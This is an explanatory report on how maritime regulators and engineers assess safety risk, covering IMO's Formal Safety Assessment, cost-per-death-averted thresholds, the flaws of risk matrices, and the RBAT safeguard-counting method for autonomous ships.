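The fire kills half the crew, and a seafarer might spend half the year on board. A seafarer's risk of dying in the fire is then 1/1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000 a year. IMO applies HSE's limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, to crew, and its limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, to passengers and people ashore. Risks below 1 in a million a year are again broadly acceptable. The crew's risk from the fire is therefore tolerable if it is also ALARP.

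A single F-N limit for all ships would be hard to justify, because a small coaster and a cruise ship carry very different numbers of people and earn very different amounts. In 2000 Norway proposed to IMO that the limit for each type of ship depend on its economic value. Analysts take a country's work-related deaths per unit of economic output and allow ships the same ratio.

Suppose a country has one such death for every $1 billion of output, and a ship produces $10 million a year. That gives 0.01 deaths per ship-year. The next step is to spread this total over accidents of different sizes. On Norway's line, an accident that kills ten or more must be ten times rarer than one that kills one or more. If F₁ is the frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the ship carries at most 20 people, then

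F₁ = 0.01 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) = 0.01 ÷ 3.6, or about 1 in 360 ship-years.

Accidents that kill ten or more may then happen once in about 3,600 ship-years. The tolerable region extends a factor of ten on either side of this line, so for ten or more deaths it runs from once in 360 ship-years to once in 36,000. The cargo fire, at once in 1,000, falls inside it.

This is a practical way to set a limit without any record of disasters, but it makes the debatable value judgement that more deaths are tolerable on a more profitable ship. Like HSE's limit for workers, it also takes the existing dangers of work as its standard.

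The F-N test also requires the total risk from all accidents. A study that covers only fires cannot show that the ship meets the limit, because collisions and flooding add to the same curve. Germany and IACS proposed that analysts in such cases skip the comparison and look for cost-effective measures.

### The price of averting a death

Researchers have found that most shipping risks fall in the tolerable region, although nobody has verified this for every type of ship. The decision therefore usually depends on cost. IMO uses two indices. The gross cost of averting a fatality (GCAF) is

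GCAF = ΔC ÷ ΔR,

where ΔC is the cost of the measure per ship over the ship's lifetime and ΔR is the number of deaths that it averts. The net cost of averting a fatality (NCAF) first subtracts ΔB, the economic benefit of the measure, such as cargo saved and repairs avoided:

NCAF = (ΔC − ΔB) ÷ ΔR.

Over 25 years, the cargo fire would kill an average of 0.25 people per ship. Suppose a better extinguishing system costs $500,000 and halves the risk. It averts 0.125 deaths, so its GCAF is $4 million. Under the 2018 guidelines, a measure was worth recommending if it cost less than $3 million per death averted, so this one fails. If it also saves $200,000 in cargo and repairs, its NCAF is $2.4 million and it passes.

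Analysts can thus make a measure they like pass by finding more economic benefits for it. The 2018 guidelines warned of this kind of misuse and told analysts to look at GCAF first. Germany and IACS argued for the same order because the economic benefit is another uncertain number, which analysts don't need if the measure already passes on GCAF.

They also supported Norway's call for a higher threshold and proposed $8.7 million, based on 2019 data. The $3 million threshold came from indicators of national wealth and wellbeing but had fallen far behind them. At $8.7 million, the extinguishing system meets the cost-effectiveness threshold even without counting the value of saved cargo.

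An error in the frequency matters much more at this stage than it did in the ranking:

| Frequency of the fire | Risk index | Crew member's yearly risk | GCAF of the extinguishing system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 ship-years | 8 | 1 in 400, intolerable | $0.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 ship-years | 7 | 1 in 4,000, tolerable | $4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 ship-years | 6 | 1 in 40,000, tolerable | $40 million |

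In the top row, IMO would have to act, and the system would be highly cost-effective. In the bottom row, the system would not be cost-effective under either threshold. Someone who sees only the scores 6, 7 and 8 could easily miss this difference.

### Estimating what has never happened

Germany and IACS proposed a paragraph on catastrophes that are extremely rare and have no historical data. Under the proposal, analysts would assess these hazards properly in the ranking rather than discard them because of their low frequency. The paragraph does not specify how to estimate that frequency. When data are missing, IMO's guidelines allow physical models, simulations, analytical models and expert judgement, and they include fault trees and event trees like those used for reactors.

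A large ship might drift onto rocks after losing power. Few ships of any one type have done this, but engine failures are common enough to count. Suppose that a ship loses all power once every two years, that one in 50 of these failures happens near a coast with the wind blowing towards land, and that in one in ten of those cases neither the anchors nor a tug can hold the ship. The estimated frequency of drifting aground is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or once in 1,000 ship-years.

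The calculation is only as accurate as the figure of one in 50. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power in a storm off Norway with nearly 1,400 people on board, and came close to the rocks before the crew restarted the engines. Norwegian investigators found that the lubricating oil tanks held too little oil for such rough seas. The storm both helped to stop the engines and drove the ship towards land. If power failures are several times more likely in such weather, an analyst who uses the average rate for all weather will underestimate the risk by about the same factor.

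Historical data can also become less reliable when ships change. Germany and IACS wanted analysts to consider whether recent changes in regulation, design, operation or construction had made the data invalid. Autonomous ships are an extreme case because they have hardly any history.

Where neither records nor models are enough, analysts ask experts. IMO recommends that they report how far the experts agree, and its guidelines offer a concordance coefficient, W, as a measure. Each expert ranks the hazards from 1 for the most serious downwards. With three experts and four hazards, the ranks might be:

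| Hazard | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Sum of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Flooding | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Grounding | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Crane failure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If J is the number of experts, I the number of hazards and Rᵢ the sum of ranks for hazard i, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − J(I + 1)/2)² ÷ (J² × (I³ − I)).

The average sum of ranks is 3 × 5/2 = 7.5. The squared differences from it are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, which add up to 35. So W = 12 × 35 ÷ (9 × 60), or about 0.78. W ranges from 0, when the rankings show no overall agreement, to 1, when every expert gives the same ranking. Under the guidelines, a value above 0.7 is good agreement and a value below 0.5 is poor.

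W is useful for spotting disagreement that a panel's average ranking hides. It is much less useful for deciding whether a risk is tolerable, because it ignores the frequencies themselves. Expert A might think fires happen once in 100 ship-years and Expert B once in 100,000, and W would still be 0.78 as long as their rankings stayed the same. Experts who trained together and read the same accident reports may also agree closely and be wrong. Germany and IACS asked analysts to document the assumptions and reasoning behind each judgement, which at least lets a sceptic examine them.

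### Accidents that nobody reports

Even where ships have a long history, the databases lack much of it. IACS complained in its 2020 comments that some serious accidents have no investigation report in IMO's system. It added that IMO had no clear rule for choosing which available reports to review, and that the outcome depended partly on how many people volunteered to analyse them.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the missing share by comparing two lists. Suppose a government database holds 40 accidents, a commercial one holds 30, and 12 accidents appear in both. The government database contains 12 of the 30 accidents on the commercial list, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all accidents, there were 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 in total, and 42 of them are on neither list. The real total is probably higher, because dramatic accidents are likely to appear on both lists, while minor ones are likely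 to be missing from both.

Psarros, Skjong and Eide (2010), in *Under-reporting of maritime accidents*, compared two accident databases for Norwegian tankers over ten years. They concluded that the Norwegian authorities' database held at most 41% of the accidents, and a commercial one at most 30%. Norway is a rich country with an experienced maritime administration, so it would be optimistic to expect more complete records elsewhere.

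If a database holds 40% of accidents, the true frequency is 2.5 times the recorded one. Correcting for this adds only 0.4 to the risk index, but it multiplies the amount worth spending on safety by 2.5. Total losses are hard to hide, so the missing share is probably much larger for small fires, power failures and near misses. Analysts count these smaller events to estimate the frequency of a disaster that has never happened.

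Germany and IACS suggested checking risk models against other information, and said that a typical model should give a higher risk than the historical data because of under-reporting. This is sensible, but a model can also give a higher risk because of a bad assumption. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without an estimate of how much goes unreported.

IACS and several governments asked IMO to revise its casualty reporting system in *Proposal for a new output to revise MSC-MEPC.3/Circ.4/Rev.1* (2025). They wanted more precise categories, so that records would better reflect what happened and analysts could identify trends more accurately. They expected no extra cost to the industry. The change should improve the reports IMO receives, but it gives nobody a new reason to report an accident.

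### Double skins for bulk carriers

Bulk carriers carry loose cargo such as ore, coal and grain. On a single-skin ship, one layer of steel separates the cargo hold from the sea. Corrosion and careless unloading weaken the steel and the frames behind it, and if the side gives way, the hold floods. A ship full of iron ore can then sink within minutes. After many such ships had sunk with heavy loss of life, IMO agreed in December 1998 to apply FSA to bulk carriers.

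The United Kingdom then led an international study. Japan, South Korea and IACS submitted others, as did Norway jointly with an international trade union body. IACS concentrated on keeping water out of the bow, and Norway and the unions on life-saving equipment. The British-led study favoured a second, inner skin along the sides of new ships, and in December 2002 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided to require it on new bulk carriers at least 150 metres long.

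Greece, whose shipowners control one of the world's largest fleets, then submitted a study that compared single and double skins and concluded that the extra safety of double skins did not justify the cost. In May 2004 the committee dropped the requirement before it took effect and left double skins optional.

Studies that follow the same five steps can disagree this much because analysts must choose so many of the inputs. Suppose side failure sinks a single-skin ship once in 2,000 ship-years and kills 20 people each time. The expected toll over 25 years is 0.25 deaths per ship. If a double skin costs $500,000 and prevents 80% of these deaths, its GCAF is $2.5 million, just under the $3 million threshold. Another analyst might point out that these losses happened to old ships, and that stricter steel and inspection rules have already removed three-quarters of the risk. The double skin then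 prevents only 0.05 deaths per ship, and its GCAF is $10 million.

These numbers are invented, but the choice between them is real. The first analyst uses actual losses, but from ships unlike those under discussion. The second describes the new ships better but has to guess how well the recent rules will work, because few ships have sailed under them for long. Both approaches are reasonable, and owners who would pay for the steel predictably preferred the second.

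IACS says that FSA studies were "instrumental" in making bulk carriers safer. It cites two later papers to IMO, one by France and Germany and one by France and others, which found that the risk had fallen as the studies had predicted. This is decent evidence for the measures IMO adopted, taken together. It doesn't show whether double skins would have been worth their cost, or which changes reduced losses, since many happened at once.

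### Critics and revisions

Kontovas and Psaraftis (2009), in *Formal Safety Assessment: A Critical Review*, identified weaknesses at every step of the method and called for it to become more transparent and objective. One problem is that a cost ratio doesn't show how much risk a measure removes. A $1,000 warning system that averts 0.001 deaths per ship has a GCAF of $1 million, and ranks above a $400,000 redesign that averts 0.2 deaths at $2 million each. Both pass the $3 million test, but an analyst who chose only the measure with the lower ratio would give up nearly all of the available risk reduction.

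The ratio is even less reliable when a measure saves more money than it costs. If two measures each save a net $100,000 but avert 0.1 and 0.01 deaths respectively, their NCAFs are −$1 million and −$10 million. The second looks better because its NCAF is lower, although it averts only a tenth as many deaths.

Supporters of the method have conceded part of this criticism. Germany and IACS acknowledged that ranking by the two indices favours measures that reduce risk only slightly. They proposed that analysts also consider the size of the reduction and, if the ranking is unclear, compare costs and benefits directly. They also wanted the guidelines to define uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that most affect the result. In the bulk carrier case, a sensitivity analysis would have drawn attention to the assumed effect of the newer rules.

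IMO has responded to inconsistent studies mainly by having other specialists check them. When its committees intend to base a decision on a study, they can send it to a group of experts with experience in risk assessment and shipping. The group can find arithmetic errors, double counting and unexplained assumptions, but it has no better way than the original analysts of knowing how often an accident that nobody has seen will happen.

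In an updated review, also titled *Formal Safety Assessment*, Psaraftis noted that IMO had revised its guidelines in light of further studies and progress on environmental risk criteria. The latest revision followed the proposals from Norway, Germany and IACS. According to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, the Maritime Safety Committee agreed to the revision, including an updated cost-benefit threshold, in December 2024. IMO's environment committee approved the new guidelines the following spring.

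IACS then listed about two dozen studies, which were scattered across the papers of many meetings. Some were available only through links to outside websites that might stop working. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records broad support for a central archive, which the secretariat had already set up by the time the committee met in May. The archive's first documents included the rival studies of bulk carriers.

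## How risk matrices mislead when their inputs are weak

IMO uses its risk index for the modest task of ranking hazards for closer study, but even this ranking can go wrong because sorting risks into cells discards most of the detail in the estimates.

Suppose a matrix has a frequency boundary at 0.01 accidents a year and a severity boundary at 10 deaths. Risk A happens 0.009 times a year and kills 9 people. Risk B happens 0.011 times a year and kills an average of 1.1. Both are below the severity boundary, but only B is above the frequency boundary, so B lands in the higher cell. The expected deaths per year are

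A: 0.009 × 9 = 0.081

B: 0.011 × 1.1 = 0.0121

A is almost seven times worse, but anyone working down the list from the top will deal with B first.

Published standards can produce the same error. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 faults and repeats an example that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency category. The severity of a one-ounce leak counts as negligible, so its risk is rated medium, while the 10-pound leak is more severe and its risk is rated high. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

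### Cox's three conditions

The example comes from earlier work by Tony Cox, a risk analyst whose paper started much of the current argument. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors. If red cells are intolerable, green cells broadly acceptable and yellow cells in between, his three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) puts in plain words, are:

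- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small change in frequency or severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring:** as far as possible, risks of the same size have the same colour.

A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green one, and the lowest frequency and severity bands cannot contain any red cells. The lowest frequency band usually runs down to zero, so it includes accidents rare enough that their risk is tiny however many people they would kill.

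Disasters that have never happened tend to end up in the lowest frequency band, where Cox's conditions don't allow a red rating, although their true frequency could be 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in a billion. Splitting the band into narrower ones solves this problem in theory, but someone then has to know which new band each disaster belongs in.

The conditions also prevent only the worst mistakes. The military matrix keeps its high and low cells apart, as Cox requires, but it still ranks the two fuel leaks in the wrong order. The requirement doesn't prevent this because one leak is rated high and the other medium.

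A risk matrix is guaranteed to rank two risks correctly only when one is red and the other is green. On a two-by-two matrix with a quarter of the risks in each cell, the chance of drawing such a pair is 2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 8. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. Many of the other pairs are ties, and many are in the right order but without any guarantee.

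### Worse than tossing a coin

Cox's most alarming result applies when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst accidents are also the rarest. Put both on scales from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5, and suppose that

frequency = 0.75 − severity.

If frequency equals 0.75 minus severity, a risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix colours it green, and its size, severity times frequency, is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and is coloured yellow, but its size is only 0.09. Every yellow risk on this line is smaller than every green one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because ranking a yellow risk against a green one by colour is always wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

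Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because people take more precautions against serious accidents. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on. The correlation was −0.81, strong enough for the problem to arise, yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly. The researchers found a reversal only after adding invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data.

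The test was small, with only twelve infections, none rated above medium, and the severity scores were rough. Still, it suggests that a negative correlation alone does not make a matrix worse than chance. The real data did show a lesser fault, in that the calculated risks in the green cells differed by a factor of about 1,000.

### Moving the lines

There is no scientific method for choosing the boundaries between categories. If the frequency boundary in the opening example were 0.008 instead of 0.01, A and B would share a cell. If the severity boundary also moved from 10 deaths to 5, A would rank above B, even with no new information about either risk.

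In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that small changes in the width of a matrix's categories could greatly alter the order of priorities. They also pointed out that the top category usually has no upper limit. If that category starts at $20 million, a $20 million loss gets the same severity rating as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly the scale of BP's losses from its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

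Even the direction of the numbering can change which risk ranks first. Suppose analysts score probability and consequence from 1 to 5, with 5 as the worst, and multiply the two scores. Risk X gets 3 × 3 = 9 and risk Y gets 4 × 2 = 8, so X ranks first. If they number the same categories in reverse, with 1 as the worst, X still gets 3 × 3 = 9 and Y gets 2 × 4 = 8, but a lower score now means a higher risk, so Y ranks first.

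Of 30 petroleum papers that the three researchers surveyed, five numbered their categories downwards and 25 upwards. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which "severe losses" took priority over blowout prevention until he reversed the scale. Adding the scores, as IMO does, avoids this problem because X and Y then tie whichever way the categories are numbered.

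### Filling in and reading the grid

All these examples assume that the analyst knows the frequency and severity. When people have to judge them, they often disagree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors rated the same hazard vastly differently, and their ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced the disagreement to beliefs and worldviews that assessors seldom state. More discussion may therefore not make the ratings agree.

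People also avoid the ends of a scale. Wolters Kluwer, which sells professional information and software, cites a figure of 75% for the share of ratings in the middle categories. If that figure is right, a five-by-five matrix distinguishes risks less finely than it appears to. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know the matrix's layout may, deliberately or not, choose ratings that keep a risk from senior managers' attention.

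Readers can also have trouble using risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with British adults. In the first, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. The average score was 7.6 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and its average was just 7.75.

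The second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the labels as well. Each category stood for a likelihood or impact five times as great as the one before. Some participants saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read off the second set of labels. People who saw that set still scored higher after the researchers removed those questions.

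Most participants had little experience with matrices, so engineers might do better, though perhaps not much better. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary scales but only 56% did so with logarithmic scales. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge group, the Winton Centre, reports that coloured cells bias people's choices, and that the bias is greatest among those who are good with numbers.

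### Tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one

A matrix shows risks one at a time, so it can hide the total risk to someone who faces several. Suppose a worker faces 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them in a given year. Each risk is tolerable by itself, but together they come to about 1 in 500, twice HSE's limit for workers.

Analysts can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it. A ship fire expected 0.012 times a year is above a frequency boundary of 0.01 a year, but if the analyst lists engine-room fires and galley fires separately, at 0.006 each, both fall below it. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting" and says matrices are not effective for understanding absolute risk.

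The obvious remedy is to add the risks up. Barker, Groom and Hogan (2025), in *A Risk Aggregation Approach to Support Risk Assessment*, tried this for two hypothetical naval vessels, one with a crew and one without. They used the formula

total = Σ f × N^1.4,

where f is the frequency of each accident and N is the number of deaths. The exponent, which they attribute to HSE, gives extra weight to disasters. A hundred accidents that kill one person each contribute 100, while one accident that kills a hundred people contributes 100^1.4, or about 631.

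Each vessel had ten risks, some to safety, some to the environment and some to operations. The ministry's matrix sorts risks into classes from A, the worst, to D. The crewed vessel had six class C risks and the uncrewed one had five, with the rest in class D, so the uncrewed vessel looked slightly better by eye. The formula reversed the order, and allowing for links between the risks reversed it again:

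| How the risks are combined | Crewed vessel | Uncrewed vessel | Which looks worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting class C risks by eye | 6 | 5 | Crewed |
| Formula, independent risks | 0.0048 | 0.0064 | Uncrewed |
| Formula, linked risks | 0.067 | 0.012 | Crewed |

The totals in the table are the upper ends of ranges. The top of each frequency band is ten times the bottom. The same is true of each severity band, but the exponent raises that factor to 25. The upper end of each total's range is therefore about 250 times the lower end. With independent risks, the two vessels' totals differ by only a third, so the calculation can hardly show which vessel is more dangerous.

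The weights matter even more. Barker and colleagues used IMO's equivalent fatalities for injuries, which count a permanent injury as 0.1 to 1 death. They built a second scale to convert environmental and operational harm into the same units. On that scale, withdrawing a ship for repair in a naval base counts as 1 to 10 deaths. This risk accounts for about 40% of the uncrewed vessel's total. If the repair counted the same as a permanent injury, the total would fall to about 0.0040 and the crewed vessel would again look worse. In a separate comparison of safety risks alone, the crewed vessel's total was about 2,000 times the uncrewed vessel's.

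The other big assumption is that the risks are independent. In the last row of the table, one accident on the crewed vessel makes a much deadlier one a hundred times more likely, which multiplies the total by 14. On the uncrewed vessel, a link between two risks makes one accident ten times as severe and roughly doubles the total. (The paper prints 0.028 and 0.0068 for this row, which correspond to an exponent of 1.2, but the vessels rank in the same order.) These links are illustrative, and real ones may be harder to find. For example, staff cuts or postponed maintenance could worsen many risks at once without appearing in any of them.

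Barker and colleagues conclude that a total should support detailed assessments, not replace them. They also quote a blunter rule from Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish risk researcher: "As a general rule, one should avoid the need for aggregation". Someone ranking hazards can safely follow that advice, but a regulator checking whether a worker's total risk is below 1 in 1,000 has to add up the risks from each hazard somehow.

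### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics but argue about what the tool is for. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says that a matrix keeps a risk workshop on track and promotes discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. He agrees that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading results. The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for rough initial screening and for deciding how senior a manager should review each risk. It advises against using them to check numerical limits, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence problems. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise want matrices to inform decisions but not determine them.

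Better design can limit the errors. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) summarises recommendations from Duijm (2015). The risk rating should never fall as frequency or severity rises, the axes should be logarithmic, and analysts should preferably plot risks at exact points on a continuous diagram.

Logarithmic axes limit how badly a matrix can misrank risks. Suppose the value at the top of every band is ten times the value at the bottom, and each cell's level is the sum of its two band numbers. The risks within a cell can then differ by a factor of up to 100. A larger risk can rank below a smaller one only if it is less than ten times as large, and risks more than a hundredfold apart always come out in the right order. The opening example, with its factor of almost seven, is close to the worst case. An error of that size is acceptable for picking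 the 20 most serious hazards out of 300, but too large for deciding whether a risk is just above or just below a legal limit.

This protection depends on correct estimates and on categories with both upper and lower limits. It fails for the open-ended categories at the edges of the matrix, where the rarest and worst accidents belong.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions. Krisper would replace them with full calculation, in which analysts give each input a range and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a curve of how likely each size of loss is. This method avoids the errors that categories create, but someone still has to supply the ranges. If nobody knows how often an accident happens, the method's main advantage is that it keeps the uncertainty visible to the decision maker, though a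 matrix can show uncertainty too.

### Plotting an uncertain risk

Duijm's suggestion is to draw a box that covers every plausible combination of probability and consequence, with lines through it to mark the expected values. Suppose a refinery wants to install a new type of steam valve that has no safety record. Its engineers think that the yearly probability of an injury is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and that the victim would either need hospital treatment or be left with a lasting disability. On the matrix for the old valve, the box covers six cells:

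| Yearly probability | Hospital treatment | Lasting disability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Tolerable | Intolerable |
| 1 in 1,000 | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

A single point in the middle row would hide the intolerable cell. Counting cells would also mislead, because one intolerable cell out of six does not mean a one in six chance that the risk is intolerable.

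The decision depends on whether the refinery can rule out the combination of a 1 in 100 probability and a lasting disability. It could collect 300 valve-years of operation without an injury, which by the rule of three would put the probability below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. Or it could fit a guard that keeps the steam away from the worker's face and hands. If the guard makes a lasting disability practically impossible, the right-hand column no longer applies, and the worst remaining cell is tolerable. For a new valve, the guard is probably the better choice, since engineers can check it before anybody gets hurt and without knowing how often the valve fails.

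If the refinery does neither, whether the valve is tolerable depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who puts it on the refinery will treat the valve as intolerable until the refinery rules out the top right cell. A regulator who goes by the expected values may allow the valve.

Sometimes the uncertainty makes no difference. If the valve could cause only injuries that need first aid, every cell from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000 would be broadly acceptable, and the refinery would gain little by narrowing the estimate.

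Goerlandt and Reniers object that Duijm does not make clear what the edges of a box represent. A box drawn to include 90% of the plausible values might miss an intolerable cell that a 99% box would include. They also point out that two boxes of the same size can rest on very different evidence, such as years of measurements or a guess. They propose marking each risk with separate traffic-light ratings for its data, models, expert judgements and assumptions. Where the evidence for probability differs from the evidence for consequences, they propose rating the two separately. An expert judgement counts as strong if more than 75% of peers support it.

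Separate ratings are especially useful when engineers can calculate the damage from an accident but cannot reliably estimate how often it will happen. The box is then narrow along the severity axis and long along the frequency axis. For a fatal accident on the refinery's matrix, the box would include a tolerable cell at 1 in 10,000 and intolerable cells at every higher frequency, and choosing a single cell would mean guessing the frequency.

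## Autonomous ships and ship cyberattacks: assessing risk without frequencies

When engineers know how bad an accident would be but not how often it would happen, they can replace the frequency axis with something easier to assess. For autonomous ships, a European agency and its contractor chose to count the safeguards between a fault and an accident. For cyberattacks on ships, researchers rate how easy an attack is and what the attacker would gain.

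### Why the records of crewed ships do not transfer

Crewed ships collide and run aground often enough for analysts to estimate accident rates, but those ships rely on people to steer, keep watch and improvise. On an autonomous ship, software and operators ashore do these jobs. This removes some accidents, such as those caused by an officer falling asleep on watch, and adds others, such as those caused by a camera system failing to recognise a kayak. Accident records also leave out most faults that crews noticed and fixed, so analysts cannot use them to estimate how often software would have to do the same.

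Engineers also can't build up a frequency from the failure rates of parts, as they do for reactors. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. Random failures happen when parts such as circuit boards wear out, and records of many similar boards show how often. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, programming or maintenance planning that is typically there from the first day and stays hidden until particular circumstances expose it. A second computer protects the ship if a circuit board breaks, but if both computers run the same program, one unexpected input can make both fail. Aircraft software has the same problem.

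### Counting safeguards

No specific rules existed for autonomous ships, and the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) worried that countries would approve them to different standards. In 2020 it hired DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships, to develop a common method. According to *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025), the experts involved concluded that probabilities were unsuitable for systematic failures.

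The result was the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which has 19 steps. Assessors list what the ship has to do in each part of its voyage and which person or computer does it. For each task they consider eight ways it could go wrong (for example, the system might not act or might act too late) and six kinds of cause. That makes 48 combinations per task, but assessors can merge those that have the same consequences and safeguards. They then give each scenario three ratings.

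**Exposure** is the share of time in which the fault could lead to an accident. For example, a ship that loses its steering in deep, empty water will not hit anything. Exposure is low if the dangerous circumstances are present for less than 1% of the operating time in that part of the voyage, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above 10%.

**Severity** is the worst credible outcome if every safeguard fails. The scale has five levels, from one minor injury to more than one death. Assessors take operating restrictions into account. If a ship keeps below 5 knots in harbour, a collision with another ship might injure people without killing anyone, but a collision with a rowing boat could still kill everyone aboard the boat. Small craft may also not show up on radar, which leaves fewer safeguards. A ship might therefore pose a greater risk to kayakers than to a passenger ferry, even though a ferry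 collision could kill more people.

**Mitigation effectiveness** depends on how many safeguards would prevent the accident:

| Safeguards | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- |
| None, or very limited ones | Low |
| Fault detection and recovery built into the system | Moderate |
| At least one independent measure | Medium |
| At least two independent measures | High |
| At least three independent measures | Very high |
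| At least four independent measures | Extremely high |

Built-in recovery earns only a moderate rating because the same software error can cause a fault and disable the function that should detect it.

An independent measure must still work after the original fault and after every earlier measure has failed. One operator ashore can take part in several measures, but each must use a different way of noticing the danger. If the operator has five ways to stop the ship but only one camera that would show the rock ahead, assessors may count only one measure, because a broken camera would make all five useless.

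Assessors choose one of three matrices based on exposure, then use the severity and effectiveness ratings to look up the risk level. High, medium and low risk correspond to the intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions.

In one of Kvinnesland and colleagues' examples, a ship has no valid voyage plan and might follow an arbitrary course and run aground. The assessors count two independent measures against this. The collision-avoidance system could steer the ship away or hold it in position, and the operator could notice the danger on camera or radar. With these two measures, effectiveness is high and the risk is medium. The assessors do not count the electronic chart's alarm, because the fault that defeats the collision-avoidance system might silence it too. They also do not count the operator's ability to take over with a joystick or cut the engines, because somebody has to notice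 the danger first.

Medium ratings are common because independent measures are hard to find. For these risks, assessors consider what the same fault would lead to on a ship with a normal crew, and may accept the risk if the two cases are equivalent. They are in effect judging marginal risk, the risk a new system adds compared with a chosen baseline. This is easier than estimating absolute risk, but they still need to know how well a crew would cope.

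### Three ships on paper

DNV tried an earlier version of the method on three hypothetical designs for real Norwegian routes: an uncrewed container ship, a small uncrewed passenger ferry, and a car ferry with a reduced crew. EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) describes them in detail. Four or five DNV specialists discussed each design in a half-day workshop and analysed the remaining functions at their desks.

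In one scenario, the passenger ferry's navigation system produced plausible but wrong data. No alarm sounded, and the operator ashore was responsible only for responding to alarms. The ferry's built-in recovery was the only safeguard left, and a collision could kill several people, so the specialists rated the risk high. In another scenario, a hardware fault stopped the container ship from detecting other vessels. An operator was watching continuously and could intervene, and the ship could also hold its position or drop anchor. Because there were three independent measures, they rated the risk medium.

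Comparing the two cases suggests that the ferry's designers could have the operator watch continuously or fit a separate sensor that would reveal the wrong data. They can tell without a failure rate that either change would help, but they would need one to know how much.

The trials also exposed weaknesses. The worst outcome was usually several deaths, so the results clustered at two extremes, harmless and catastrophic. The specialists struggled to find more than two independent measures, especially when they analysed a large function such as navigation as a whole. DNV later added the exposure rating and a systematic record of operating restrictions, which help to distinguish scenarios that would otherwise look alike.

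Breaking navigation into smaller functions can reveal more independent safeguards and so lower the rating. This is legitimate if the safeguards are in fact independent. But an assessor who wants a lower rating could keep dividing the system until they get one, as with accident splitting on a risk matrix.

The trials are good evidence that specialists can use RBAT to find gaps in a design, but poor evidence that its conclusions are correct, because the specialists worked for the company that developed the method and the ships had no accidents to compare with the ratings. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that the analysis of safeguards was the most challenging part on real projects. RBAT also does not directly cover an operator who supervises several ships. If one ship needs the operator's full attention, the others lose a safeguard.

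### The code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships. It is non-mandatory and took effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). An advanced draft also covered remotely controlled ships and ships with crew on board, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* explains.

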